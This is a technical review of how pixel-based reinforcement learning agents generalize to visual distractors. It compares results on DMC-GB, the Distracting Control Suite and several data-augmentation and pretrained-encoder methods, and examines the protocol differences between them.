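The term comes from Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They changed only what the agent observes and kept the underlying task fixed. By their definition, the agent overfits to properties of the observation that are unrelated to how the task evolves. A shadow fits this definition poorly because it moves with the robot's pose, so in the earlier notation it depends on s and not on ξ.

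Losing the floor as a cue to speed can't explain the whole drop in score on walker walk either. On walker stand, where speed doesn't matter, RAD's score still drops from 745 to 231 and CURL's from 852 to 45, which means these agents couldn't keep the robot upright.

Separating clutter from the missing floor and shadow would take four tests of the same trained agent, with the same clips wherever video appears:

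| | Floor and shadow present | Floor and shadow removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Original sky** | Training scene | Original sky all around the robot |
| **Video** | Video in the sky only | Video all around the robot |

DMC-GB tests agents with the floor and shadow visible, both with and without video clutter, and with clutter but no floor or shadow, though the two cluttered conditions use different clips. It doesn't test removing the floor and shadow without adding clutter. If RAD still walked in that scene, the clutter would explain its score of 56. If it fell over, the loss of the floor and shadow would be enough to explain the score. A further test could address the conjecture directly by keeping the floor and removing only the shadow.

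Even a drop in return in the top right cell could have two explanations. The agent may have needed information from the floor, or the unfamiliar image of a robot without ground may have disrupted its encoder. Training a new agent in the scene without a floor would help distinguish these explanations. If the new agent reached the usual return, that would show that the rest of the image contains all the information the task requires.

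### One factor at a time

*Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (Grigsby and Qi, 2020) used a design similar to part of this one. Its benchmark, DMC Remastered, draws floors from more than 300 textures, such as grass, sand and concrete, and backgrounds from more than 100 landscape photographs. Grigsby and Qi trained agents with the original graphics, then altered one factor at a time and scored each agent in 100 versions of the scene, with three starting positions per version. The table shows average results over five runs for their strongest agent with weak augmentation, SAC with DrQ's padding and cropping.

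| Task | Unaltered | Light | Camera | Body color | Floor | Background | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup catch | 935 | 919 | 873 | 261 | 147 | 119 | 103 |
| Walker walk | 919 | 830 | 518 | 551 | 31 | 106 | 28 |
| Finger spin | 917 | 873 | 442 | 525 | 470 | 98 | 7 |
| Cheetah run | 713 | 322 | 259 | 471 | 128 | 311 | 20 |
| Cartpole balance | 987 | 963 | 878 | 655 | 565 | 422 | 219 |
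| Hopper stand | 878 | 765 | 195 | 403 | 46 | 40 | 3 |
| **Mean** | **891** | **779** | **528** | **478** | **231** | **183** | **63** |

On average, a new background lowers the score most, and a new floor lowers it almost as much. On walker walk, the new floor has the larger effect, cutting the agent's score from 919 to 31. This test changes only the floor's appearance, so a drop as large as the one on video_hard can happen without removing the floor. Reliance on the look of the original floor is therefore a plausible cause of much of RAD's fall. The test doesn't show whether losing sight of the shadow also matters, because a shadow may be hard to see on gravel or grass. DMC Remastered can also vary the visibility of the robot's reflection in the floor, as a check for extreme overfitting, but Grigsby and Qi give no separate scores for it.

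Grigsby and Qi conclude that all the methods adapt well to changes in lighting. Most of their table supports this, but the agent lost more than half its return on cheetah run. They deliberately limited the camera to small shifts and tilts, and the agent still lost over three-quarters of its return on hopper stand.

The training method affected which changes an agent could tolerate. When the camera was moved in the walker walk task, CURL kept 86 percent of its return (533 of 623), while an agent that learned its features by reconstruction kept 23 percent (146 of 644). Grigsby and Qi suggest this is because the reconstruction agent was the only one trained without random crops, which resemble small camera movements.

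The tests also included two strong augmentations: color jitter, which shuffles the colors of the training images, and network randomization, which passes each image through a convolutional layer with random weights. With color jitter, scores on new floors rose from 31 to 535 for walker walk and from 147 to 949 for ball in cup catch. The camera scores changed little, with walker walk going from 518 to 460. Color jitter apparently taught the agents to tolerate new surfaces but not new viewpoints.

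To find where the failure begins, Grigsby and Qi rendered a single task state with hundreds of different floors and passed the images through trained encoders. An ideal encoder would return identical features for all of them. In ball in cup catch, the features varied much more in agents trained with crops alone than in agents trained with network randomization. The actor in the crop-only agents was therefore receiving different features for the same state, so its errors started in the encoder.

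### Reliance on one scene and the ability to learn

Like all zero-shot scores, these show how much agents rely on the scene they were trained in, but not whether they could have learned to ignore the changes. A low score could even mean that the altered scene is too hard for any agent.

Grigsby and Qi found evidence that the altered pictures still contain enough information to control the robot. They trained agents from scratch in three altered versions of walker walk, each with a fixed new appearance. CURL and the reconstruction agent learned well in all three, but the agent with DrQ's crops failed early in training in one of them. In ball in cup catch, more than 60 altered versions were only slightly harder than the original. Most of the lost return therefore comes from the switch between scenes.

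Learning in a single altered scene is easier than learning to ignore changes in a scene's appearance. Grigsby and Qi made a first attempt at the harder problem using eight copies of the simulator, each with a different appearance. They got good results only on the simplest tasks and dropped the experiment because of the computation it would likely require.

Newer agents have the same weakness when their training doesn't address it. Park and colleagues trained agents in the unaltered scene and scored them on six control-suite tasks with seven kinds of visual change, each at two strengths. TD-MPC2, which plans its actions with a learned world model, averaged 599 over all the altered settings but did much worse in some of them. Its normalized score fell to about 0.05 when video replaced the whole background and to about 0.32 with strong changes to the background's color. SimGRL, a method that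 blends other pictures into its training images, scored about 0.79 in the same video test.

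## Tests on agents trained with distractors present

In a second experiment, Stone and colleagues trained the same algorithms under distraction, again with five random seeds per task and 500,000 steps.

### One perturbation at a time

Training with distractors present helped a great deal with backgrounds, somewhat with camera shifts and hardly at all with color changes. The table shows the share of its undistracted return that an agent kept when it trained with a single perturbation, averaged over the six tasks. The perturbation strengths match the suite's easy and medium levels.

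| Agent | Level | Camera | Color | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with RAD | Easy, static | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| | Easy, dynamic | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| | Medium, static | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Medium, dynamic | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | Easy, static | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| | Easy, dynamic | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| | Medium, static | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| | Medium, dynamic | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

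The best agents trained in the unaltered scene lost half their return before the video in the sky reached 10 percent opacity. QT-Opt with RAD, trained with eight fully opaque moving videos, kept 83 percent of its return. These agents also trained with the suite's see-through floor, which may account for some of the gain. They were tested on the same videos they trained on.

Training with camera shifts helps only a little at these strengths. At β = 0.2, the best agents trained without them lost about half their return, and agents trained with them still lost 39 to 55 percent. With color changes, QT-Opt had little room to improve, but SAC with RAD lost 20 to 36 percent of its return even though the changes were present throughout its training.

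### More training videos

Stone and colleagues also varied the number of training videos. As the number increased, agents scored lower on the training videos, while their scores on the 30 held-out videos rose at first and then leveled off.

The plateau seems to depend on the algorithm. Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*, compared agents trained on 2 and on 60 moving videos, with no camera or color changes, and scored them all on the 30 held-back ones. Their own agent, CoRe, learns a world model that predicts the features of the next image instead of its pixels. PSE adds a training signal to DrQ that gives similar features to situations in which a trained agent would behave alike. These are averages over the six tasks after 500,000 steps:

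| Agent | 2 training videos | 60 training videos |
|---|---|---|
| CURL | 593 | 525 |
| PSE | 734 | 719 |
| CoRe | 665 | 855 |

CoRe gained 190 points from the extra videos, while PSE gained nothing. Nearly all of CURL's loss comes from ball in cup catch, where its return fell from 580 to 220. A plateau on unseen videos therefore does not prove that extra training videos have stopped adding useful variety.

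Training on two videos can be enough on some tasks. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) trained SAC with DrQ on two clips and tested it on the 30 new ones. It scored 931 on reacher easy, close to the 968 that Stone and colleagues' version scored without distractors. On cheetah run it scored only 220, compared with their 546.

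### Moving and still distractors

Whether a distractor moved made a difference for agents trained under distraction, but not for agents trained in the unaltered scene. Stone and colleagues found that agents scored higher when trained with moving cameras and videos than with still ones, and they suggest that the agent sees more variety when the distractor changes every frame instead of every episode.

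At the standard strengths, all four agents with random cropping kept more of their return with moving video backgrounds than with still frames, at both levels. But in every case, agents kept less of their return with a moving camera than with a still one, so any advantage of a moving camera must appear at higher strengths. A moving camera shifts the robot between stacked frames, which could cancel the benefit of extra variety.

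Playing the video adds variety mostly through new pairings of background and robot pose. Four clips of a few seconds contain a few hundred frames, so an agent that sees one random still frame in each of 500 episodes already sees many of them. With a still background, the agent sees one picture for a whole episode, and the critic may learn to associate that picture with how well the episode went. Nobody has tested this, though it would fit the large gap between 0.41 and 0.75 for SAC with RAD.

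### All three perturbations together

On the suite's standard levels, the mean returns over the six tasks were:

| Agent | No distractors | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC with RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC with DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
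| QT-Opt with DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

Even on the easy level, the best agent lost more than half its return. On dynamic medium, all six agents scored between 86 and 103, including the two without cropping. Stone and colleagues report that these scores barely exceed those of the blind baseline, an agent whose camera faces away. They plot the baseline's returns without giving the numbers, but these must be not far below 100. At this level, the benchmark could hardly distinguish the 2021 agents from one another or from the blind baseline.

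Distractors also change the ranking. Without them, SAC with RAD and QT-Opt with RAD score about the same, at 836 and 820, but QT-Opt leads at every level of combined distractors. Tuning probably doesn't explain this, because Stone and colleagues used published settings throughout, and QT-Opt's had been tuned only for learning from states.

The lead is clearest on static easy, at 135 points, or more than five standard errors. On dynamic easy it is 73 points, less than two standard errors. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* restates the two dynamic easy scores with 95 percent confidence intervals, 270 ± 55 and 343 ± 43, which overlap. The 14-point lead on dynamic medium means little because the scores there are so close to the blind score.

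CURL, which is built on SAC, scored 418 on static easy and 223 on dynamic medium in tests by Srivastava and colleagues. These scores are well above those of QT-Opt with RAD, even though Srivastava and colleagues used held-back videos, so it would be wrong to conclude that SAC itself copes badly with distractors. The encoder's additional training signal seems to matter more than the choice between SAC and QT-Opt.

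### Differences between tasks

The averages hide large differences, as the returns of QT-Opt with RAD show:

| Task | No distractors | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup catch | 968 | 218 | 490 | 172 | 132 |
| Cartpole swingup | 843 | 446 | 467 | 297 | 241 |
| Cheetah run | 538 | 220 | 170 | 130 | 52 |
| Finger spin | 953 | 711 | 393 | 234 | 25 |
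| Reacher easy | 969 | 181 | 428 | 94 | 105 |
| Walker walk | 648 | 128 | 109 | 63 | 64 |

Stone and colleagues single out cheetah run and walker walk as the tasks with the lowest scores. Both have more action dimensions than the other tasks. But cheetah run also has the lowest return without distractors. On static easy, the agent kept 41 percent of its distractor-free return on cheetah run, compared with 23 percent on ball in cup catch and 19 percent on reacher easy. Walker walk is low in both score and percentage kept (20 percent), but CURL reached 678 on this task on dynamic easy, so the poor walker scores reflect these particular agents more than the task.

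On dynamic medium, all six agents scored between 165 and 243 on cartpole swingup and between 1 and 63 on finger spin. An agent that sees almost nothing can apparently still collect a fair amount of reward on cartpole but next to none on finger spin, so the two returns are not comparable as measures of vision. A return of 241 on cartpole swingup therefore does not by itself show that it is the most robust task.

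Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2022), in *Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions*, found cartpole surprisingly hard for such a simple task. Like Hansen and colleagues, they attribute this to its long action repeat. That can be only part of the explanation, because when the setting changed from static to dynamic medium, QT-Opt with RAD lost about a fifth of its return on cartpole but nearly nine-tenths on finger spin, where the action repeat is 2.

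The order of the tasks by score differs between static easy and dynamic easy. Finger spin scores higher than reacher easy when the distractors are static (711 vs. 181), but lower when they move (393 vs. 428).

### Do perturbations compound?

Stone and colleagues conclude that perturbations do more damage together than they would if their effects were independent. They estimate the independent case by multiplying the fractions of return that an agent keeps under each perturbation alone. With dynamic perturbations at the medium level, QT-Opt with RAD kept 0.52 of its return under camera changes, 0.91 under color changes and 0.83 under background changes. The product is 0.52 × 0.91 × 0.83 = 0.39, but the agent kept only 0.13 under all three together. The combined score was below the product in all 16 comparisons, which cover four agents at two levels, each with static and dynamic perturbations.

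One objection is that these are fractions of the raw return, part of which a blind agent would collect anyway. Only the return above that floor depends on vision. The table repeats the calculation with an assumed floor of 90, a little below the agent's combined score of 103:

| Perturbation | Approximate return | Fraction of raw return | Fraction of return above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 820 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
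| Camera | 426 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Color | 746 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Background | 681 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| All three, predicted | 322 (raw) or 335 (with floor) | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| All three, measured | 103 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Subtracting the floor strengthens the conclusion. The fraction of 0.02 is unreliable because a slightly different floor would change it severalfold. The predicted return is stable, since any floor between 0 and 100 puts it between 322 and about 336, far above 103.

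This holds in general. Let b be the blind return as a fraction of the undistracted return, and let f₁ and f₂ be the raw fractions left by two perturbations. Taking the floor into account raises the predicted combined fraction above f₁f₂ by

b(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) / (1 − b),

which is positive whenever both perturbations lower the return. The same reasoning extends to a third. A floor can therefore hide compounding, but it can't create it.

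Averaging over tasks is a more serious problem. Suppose that camera shifts reduced the return to zero on three of six tasks, and video backgrounds did the same on the other three. Each distractor alone would halve the average return, so multiplying the two effects would give a predicted average of a quarter of the original for the combination. The measured average would be zero, although neither distractor had made the other's effect worse on any single task.

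Averaging has a limited effect, because losses that fall on different tasks can at most add up. For QT-Opt with RAD on dynamic medium, the separate losses of 48, 9 and 17 percent add up to 74 percent, which would leave 26 percent of the return, or about 213 points. The agent scored 103, about half of that, so averaging can't explain the result. Both cropped QT-Opt agents also fall below this stricter limit on dynamic easy, where QT-Opt with RAD kept 0.42 of its return instead of at least 0.64.

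The evidence is much weaker for some other comparisons. In the static easy setting, SAC with RAD has a product of 0.24 and a combined score of 0.22, a difference smaller than the standard error. Stone and colleagues note that the effect is stronger in the dynamic setting.

Results on robot manipulation are mixed, partly because researchers use different standards. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines independence for models that control a robot arm from images and written instructions. Its measure is a covariance, but the sign depends on how the combined success rate compares with the product of the separate rates, which is the same comparison that Stone and colleagues make.

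*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee et al., 2023) compares the effect of each pair of changes with that of the harder change alone. In simulation, the results for 16 of 21 pairs were within 6 percent of those for the harder change, which suggests that paired changes do less damage than they would if their effects multiplied. On a physical robot, a new table texture cut the success rate from 91.7 to 52.8 percent, and adding a new background left it at 55.6 percent. The physical test provides little evidence about compounding because the new background alone had lowered the success rate by less than 3 percentage points.

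*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, 2024) reports that single perturbations lower success in simulated manipulation by 30 to 50 percent, and that several at once lower it by more than 75 percent. Two independent losses of 50 percent would already lower success by 75 percent, so the larger drop does not by itself show that perturbations worsen each other's effects.

Xie and colleagues trained their robots on demonstrations and introduced the new conditions only at test time, whereas agents in the Distracting Control Suite had to learn the task from reward with all three perturbations present. The effects of the perturbations could therefore compound during learning. If each one delays the point at which an agent starts to improve, all three together may delay it past the end of training.

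### Slow learning or inability to learn

All of Stone and colleagues' scores come after 500,000 steps. A low return at that point could mean that the agent can't learn the task under distraction or that it needs more time. Srivastava and colleagues trained CoRe for twice as long, with ten seeds, and show how much the budget can matter:

| Setting | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 853 | 879 |
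| Easy, dynamic | 586 | 722 |
| Medium, dynamic | 480 | 684 |
| Hard, dynamic | 307 | 467 |

With longer training, CoRe's return on dynamic medium rose from 56 to 78 percent of its undistracted return, and all six tasks improved. About half of the apparent loss from the distractors was therefore due to slow learning. On dynamic hard, most tasks were still improving when training ended.

The same may not be true of simpler agents. When Agarwal and colleagues trained SAC with DrQ for another 500,000 steps on its two training videos, its return on unseen videos rose from 549 to 709 on walker walk and from 582 to 689 on cartpole swingup, but barely changed on cheetah run, from 220 to 219. Scores are also not necessarily low after only 500,000 steps. The agent in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* averages 701 on dynamic easy with that budget, about twice the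 return of QT-Opt with RAD.

A fixed budget also affects how strong the training distractors should be. Dupuis and colleagues trained their agent, DIQL, on pairs of images of the same moment, one unaltered and one altered, and tested it at several levels with unseen videos. After training with color and video changes but a fixed camera, DIQL lost more than half its score when the camera moved at β = 0.1. Training on the medium level made it less sensitive, with a drop of roughly 30 percent from medium to hard, but lowered its scores overall. They attribute the lower scores to a harder training task with the same network and training time.

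## Tests of data augmentation and pretrained encoders

RAD with random crops alone scores only 56 on walker walk under video_hard. Strong augmentation changes the stored images far more than cropping does before the agent learns from them. The agent still collects all its experience in the unaltered scene, so researchers count its scores in other scenes as zero-shot.

### Overlay and random convolution

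*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* introduced random overlay, which blends a training image o with an unrelated photograph ε:

o′ = (1 − α)o + αε

The paper uses α = 0.5, so a pixel value of 200 blended with a value of 40 in the photograph becomes 120. It takes the photographs from Places, a collection of 1.8 million pictures of scenes. The photograph covers the whole frame, including the robot, which loses half its contrast.

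The other common choice is random convolution, which Grigsby and Qi tested under the name network randomization. It changes colors and fine textures but adds no new objects to the image.

### SODA's consistency loss

Training an agent directly on such images can ruin its learning. The same paper therefore proposed SODA, in which the actor and critic learn only from images without strong augmentation. A separate loss trains their shared encoder to give an image and its altered copy similar features:

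1. The encoder and two small networks turn the altered image o′ into a vector ẑ of 100 numbers.
2. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, with its own small network, turns the original image o into a vector z* of the same length.
3. Training reduces the loss L = ‖ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z*/‖z*‖‖².

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so L equals 2 − 2 cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. The slow copy moves 0.5 percent of the way toward the current encoder at each update, which keeps the target fairly stable.

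An encoder could bring this loss to zero by producing the same features for every image. But those features would be useless to the critic, whose errors also train the encoder.

Blending in photographs improves scores more than adding the consistency loss does. On video_easy, averaged over the benchmark's five tasks, SAC scored 521 with crops alone, 743 when it trained directly on overlaid images and 810 with SODA, so overlay alone accounts for about three-quarters of SODA's gain over crops. With random convolution, direct training lowered the score to 277, while SODA scored 583.

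### SVEA's change to the critic

Hansen and colleagues traced much of the instability to the critic's target, r + γV(s′). Randomly altering the next image gives the same stored experience a different target each time the agent learns from it. The critic then learns from noisy targets, and its errors carry over into later targets.

Their method, SVEA, alters only the current image in the critic's input. With y as the target from the unaltered next image, the critic's loss is:

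L = ½(Q(o, a) − y)² + ½(Q(o′, a) − y)²

SVEA trains the critic to give the same value to the original and the altered image. The actor trains only on unaltered images, so any robustness it gains comes through the encoder it shares with the critic. SVEA needs no extra network, unlike SODA.

Hansen and colleagues showed that indiscriminate augmentation can greatly reduce returns. Adding random convolution to RAD cut its return on walker walk in the training scene from 883 to 260. There is weaker evidence for leaving the targets specifically unaltered. SVEA scored 760 on walker walk under color_hard, compared with 605 when the targets were altered too, but both scores had standard deviations of about 145 over five runs.

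Under video_hard, SODA and SVEA with overlay average 442 and 468, about four times RAD's 106. SVEA's lead is small, and on walker walk SODA scores slightly higher, 381 to 377. These results use the same network design, tasks and training length of 500,000 steps. The underlying agents differ slightly, since SODA uses random crops and SVEA uses DrQ's random shifts.

### Frozen features from photographs

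The encoders in SODA and SVEA learn from scratch, on images of one simulated robot. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIE-G, an agent that instead takes features from a ResNet-18 network already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet. The network's weights stay frozen, and only the layers after it learn the control task.

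The table gives returns under video_hard. DrQ-v2 is the agent on which PIE-G is built.

| Task | RAD | DrQ-v2 | SODA | SVEA | PIE-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 56 | 34 | 381 | 377 | 600 |
| Walker stand | 231 | 151 | 771 | 834 | 852 |
| Cartpole swingup | 110 | 130 | 429 | 393 | 401 |
| Ball in cup catch | 97 | 97 | 327 | 403 | 786 |
| Finger spin | 34 | 21 | 302 | 335 | 762 |
| **Mean** | **106** | **87** | **442** | **468** | **680** |

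Nearly all of PIE-G's lead over SVEA comes from three tasks, and they score about the same on the other two. PIE-G has no lead on video_easy, where the floor remains visible and it averages 835 to SVEA's 848.

The comparison between PIE-G and SVEA mixes two protocols. The SVEA scores in Yuan and colleagues' table are identical to those Hansen and colleagues published, while PIE-G uses a newer base agent, DrQ-v2. PIE-G also uses an action repeat of 2 in every task, so it makes more decisions per episode than SVEA in all but finger spin. DrQ-v2 is not robust by itself, averaging only 87, but it could still contribute to PIE-G's score in combination with the other changes.

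Further experiments by Yuan and colleagues suggest why the pretrained features help:

- **Layer:** With altered colors, PIE-G scored 884 on walker walk using features from the second of the network's four blocks, but only 306 using the fourth. The early blocks preserve the robot's outline, while the last block mainly encodes what kind of object is in the picture.
- **Freezing:** When the encoder continued to learn during the control task, the video_hard score on walker walk fell from 600 to 455. Training on a single scene apparently undoes some of the robustness.
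- **Source of the features:** An encoder from CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, scored 615 on the same test. MoCo-v2, which learns without labels, scored 585. An encoder trained on Ego4D, a collection of first-person video, reached only 441.

The MoCo-v2 result indicates that ImageNet's class labels are not essential, but the type of image seems to matter. Yuan and colleagues attribute Ego4D's lower score to its first-person viewpoint.

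PIE-G's scores come from more than its pretrained features. Its actor and critic also train with strong augmentation. Its encoder uses batch normalization, which rescales features using their mean and variance. PIE-G recalculates these statistics from the test images, which Yuan and colleagues found raised scores in the hardest settings. The agent learns no new weights during the test, but it adjusts to the altered scene, so its result is not strictly zero-shot.

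### Removing the background

Other methods try to separate the robot from its surroundings. *MaDi* (Grooten et al., 2023) adds a small network that dims irrelevant pixels before the image reaches the actor and critic. The network is trained on the critic's errors, without labels showing where the robot is. *Focus On What Matters* introduces SMG, which learns separate features for the relevant and irrelevant parts of the image and reconstructs the image from both.

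Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, report an average of 749 for SMG on video_hard and 797 for their own method, ACO-MoE. ACO-MoE cleans each image before passing it to an existing agent, in this case DreamerV3, the later version of Dreamer. One part of the network selects one of nine repair modules for the current frame. That module produces a repaired image ô and a mask m, with values near 1 on the robot and near 0 elsewhere. The agent receives:

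x̃ = ô · m + b(1 − m)

Here b is a constant background color. If the mask is accurate, the video disappears.

The agent never trains in altered scenes, but the repair network's training data include frames altered with DMC-GB's own perturbations, each paired with the clean frame and a mask of the robot. The masks come from a segmentation model, SAM 3.1, prompted with text written by another AI model. The score of 797 is therefore not a zero-shot result. Even if all the test clips were new, the score would show only that the system can handle new examples of a kind of change it was trained on.

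A harder test used six types of image corruption absent from the repair network's training. The system kept 70 to 97 percent of its return on clean images. Fang and colleagues also tested the system on a physical robot arm, as Grooten and colleagues did with MaDi.

Most of the robustness to video backgrounds comes from the mask. Removing the mask loss from training lowered the video_hard average by 57 percent, compared with 11 percent for removing the image-repair loss.

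Fang and colleagues' results also help answer whether video_hard removes information an agent needs. They trained DreamerV3 on clean images with everything except the robot and task objects masked out. It averaged 769 over eight tasks, compared with 767 when trained on full scenes. On walker walk, it scored 974 without the floor, which may be a convenient cue to speed but isn't needed to walk almost perfectly. DreamerV3 has a memory of earlier frames, which may help it estimate speed, so the result might not hold for agents that receive only three frames. Even so, missing information is an unlikely explanation for scores as low as 56.

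### Which scores share a protocol

The video_hard averages rise from 106 for RAD to 797 for ACO-MoE, but they do not come from one continuous series of tests:

| Method | Mean on video_hard | Base agent | Training length | Added images or features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 442 | SAC | 500,000 steps | Places photographs |
| SVEA | 468 | SAC | 500,000 steps | Places photographs |
| PIE-G | 680 | DrQ-v2 | 500,000 interactions, action repeat 2 | ImageNet features and strong augmentation |
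| ACO-MoE | 797 | DreamerV3 | 1 million steps | Frames altered as in the benchmark, with masks |

Only the SODA and SVEA scores and the RAD, CURL, DrQ and PAD scores in Hansen and colleagues' comparison come from nearly the same protocol. The base agent can also affect scores greatly. The DreamerV3 agent used with ACO-MoE, for example, scores only 543 on finger spin even with clean images, whereas SVEA scores 972 on that task with strongly altered colors.

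On color_hard, ACO-MoE averages 806, the highest score in Fang and colleagues' comparison, but SVEA's published scores from 2021 average 889 over the benchmark's five original tasks. An average reflects both an agent's skill at the task and its robustness, so ACO-MoE may remove distractors well but score lower because its base agent is weaker.

VIGOR, a 2026 method by Park and colleagues, follows yet another protocol. It builds on TD-MPC2, whose world model predicts several steps ahead. An altered image can distort the features at the start of a prediction, and the error may grow with each step. VIGOR therefore starts some predictions from overlaid images and trains the predicted features to match those of later, weakly augmented images. A second loss, adapted from SODA, keeps the encoder's features similar for overlaid and weakly augmented images.

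Park and colleagues' tests follow the protocol of RL-ViGen. These are the averages over all the altered settings:

| Agent | Mean return |
|---|---|
| VIGOR | 778 |
| SRM | 752 |
| SVEA | 726 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 |

SRM is another augmentation method, which masks parts of an image's frequency spectrum. VIGOR scores only 3.4 percent higher than SRM, although their confidence intervals do not overlap. Agents without strong augmentation score much higher here than on video_hard. DrQ-v2, for example, averages 626 here but 87 on the five video_hard tasks, so VIGOR's 778 cannot be ranked against ACO-MoE's 797.

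VIGOR applies overlay to only half of each training batch. When Park and colleagues applied it to the whole batch, performance fell to 48 percent of VIGOR's. If that percentage applies to the mean return, the result would be about 373, well below the score of TD-MPC2 without overlay. Strong augmentation can therefore harm an agent with a world model as well as one without.

### Does overlay rehearse the test?

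Overlay trains the encoder on images of a robot mixed with photographs from Places, and the video settings then test it on a robot in front of natural video. The training and test images are even more alike on video_hard, because its clips show houses and Places contains many pictures of rooms and buildings. A high score might therefore reflect training on similar images rather than an ability to find the robot in any surroundings.

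The results for different augmentations allow a partial check. Each score below averages the benchmark's five tasks, and gains are measured for SODA over RAD and for SVEA over DrQ.

| Method | Strong augmentation | color_hard | Gain | video_easy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | None | 568 | | 521 | |
| SODA | Convolution | 850 | 282 | 583 | 62 |
| SODA | Overlay | 826 | 258 | 810 | 289 |
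| DrQ | None | 603 | | 578 | |
| SVEA | Convolution | 895 | 292 | 687 | 109 |
| SVEA | Overlay | 889 | 286 | 848 | 270 |

The random convolution results support the objection, since this augmentation changes colors and helps far more with new colors than with video. Training on the benchmark's random colors has the same limit. SAC trained this way averaged 503 on video_easy, slightly less than RAD, which had seen only the original colors.

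Overlay improves color_hard scores almost as much as convolution does, although to a person an overlaid image looks little like a recolored scene. This counts against a simple version of the objection, that augmentation helps only when it resembles the test images. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* suggests that overlay covers more kinds of variation than convolution. The overlaid photograph adds new edges and textures but also tints the scene beneath it, so training with overlay may prepare an agent for color changes too.

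Overlay also hides different parts of the image than the video tests do, which should make the tests harder. It blends a photograph equally over the robot and background, so half of the original scene remains visible. In video_hard, the robot is fully visible but nothing else from the original scene remains. SODA's return on walker walk falls by half from video_easy to video_hard, which shows that training with overlay leaves an agent far from fully prepared for the harder test.

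The paper's simulated robot-arm task includes changes that overlay does not imitate, such as a moved camera. SODA with overlay had a return of 21.3 in the training scene, 18.0 with new colors and 13.9 with video backgrounds. With random convolution, the returns were 14.4, 1.4 and −4.5. Overlay evidently prepared the agent for more than a new background, but the test does not measure how much of the remaining return depends on tolerating camera movement.

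Hansen and colleagues' tests on the altered Distracting Control Suite have the same limitation. At the lowest intensity, SVEA scored 42 percent higher than DrQ. The tests changed colors and backgrounds as well as moving the camera, so better tolerance of color and background changes could explain the whole improvement.

Park and colleagues argue that VIGOR's robustness does not depend on overlay, because it still generalized well when they used other kinds of augmentation instead. This is evidence against a narrow form of rehearsal, in which only training on photographs prepares an agent for video. But their main score averages over seven kinds of visual change, so it could stay high even if one augmentation left the agent weak against one of them.

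### Rotation and shift

The sharpest test uses the geometric settings of DMC-GB2. In *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) trained SVEA and several variants with six strong augmentations: convolution, overlay, rotation, shift, convolution combined with overlay, and rotation combined with shift. They trained DrQ with only its usual small shifts. Each score is an average over six tasks and all test settings in the group.

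| Agent | Strong augmentation of the actor | Strong augmentation of the critic | Geometric tests | Photometric tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | None | None | 184 | 322 |
| DrQ with augmentation everywhere | All inputs | All inputs | 217 | 246 |
| SVEA | None | Selected inputs | 232 | 527 |
| SADA without critic augmentation | Selected inputs | None | 655 | 432 |
| SADA | Selected inputs | Selected inputs | 690 | 658 |

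SVEA performs fairly well with new colors and video backgrounds but scores little better than DrQ under rotation and shift. On finger spin with large shifts, SVEA scores 13, while SADA, the method the paper proposes, scores 802. But on ball in cup catch with large shifts, DrQ and SVEA both score about 675.

The low average is surprising because SVEA's critic had trained on rotated and shifted images. The cause is how a convolutional encoder represents position. Each layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly they respond at every location. A filter can learn to respond to the edge of a leg whatever its color, so recoloring the leg can leave the output unchanged, but moving the leg changes where the response appears in the output.

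Hansen and colleagues' encoder outputs a grid of 21 by 21 positions, spaced two pixels apart in the image. A shift of 16 pixels, the maximum in Almuzairee and colleagues' training, therefore moves a response eight positions along the grid. The next layer has a separate weight for each position, so it receives a very different input. Rotation also changes the direction of edges, and a filter that responds to vertical edges may not respond to horizontal ones.

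Almuzairee and colleagues conclude that the output of a convolutional encoder cannot become invariant to geometric changes such as rotations and shifts. Later layers can still learn to compensate for these changes if they train on altered images. In SVEA, the critic's later layers train on such images but the actor's do not, so the critic may learn to value a rotated image correctly while the actor still chooses the wrong action. Measurements of trained SVEA actors fit this account, since their actions changed much more when images were altered geometrically than when they were altered photometrically.

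SADA gives the actor the missing practice without making its training signal noisy. The actor chooses one action from the original image and another from the altered image. The critic then evaluates both actions using the original image:

L = −½Q(o, π(o)) − ½Q(o, π(o′))

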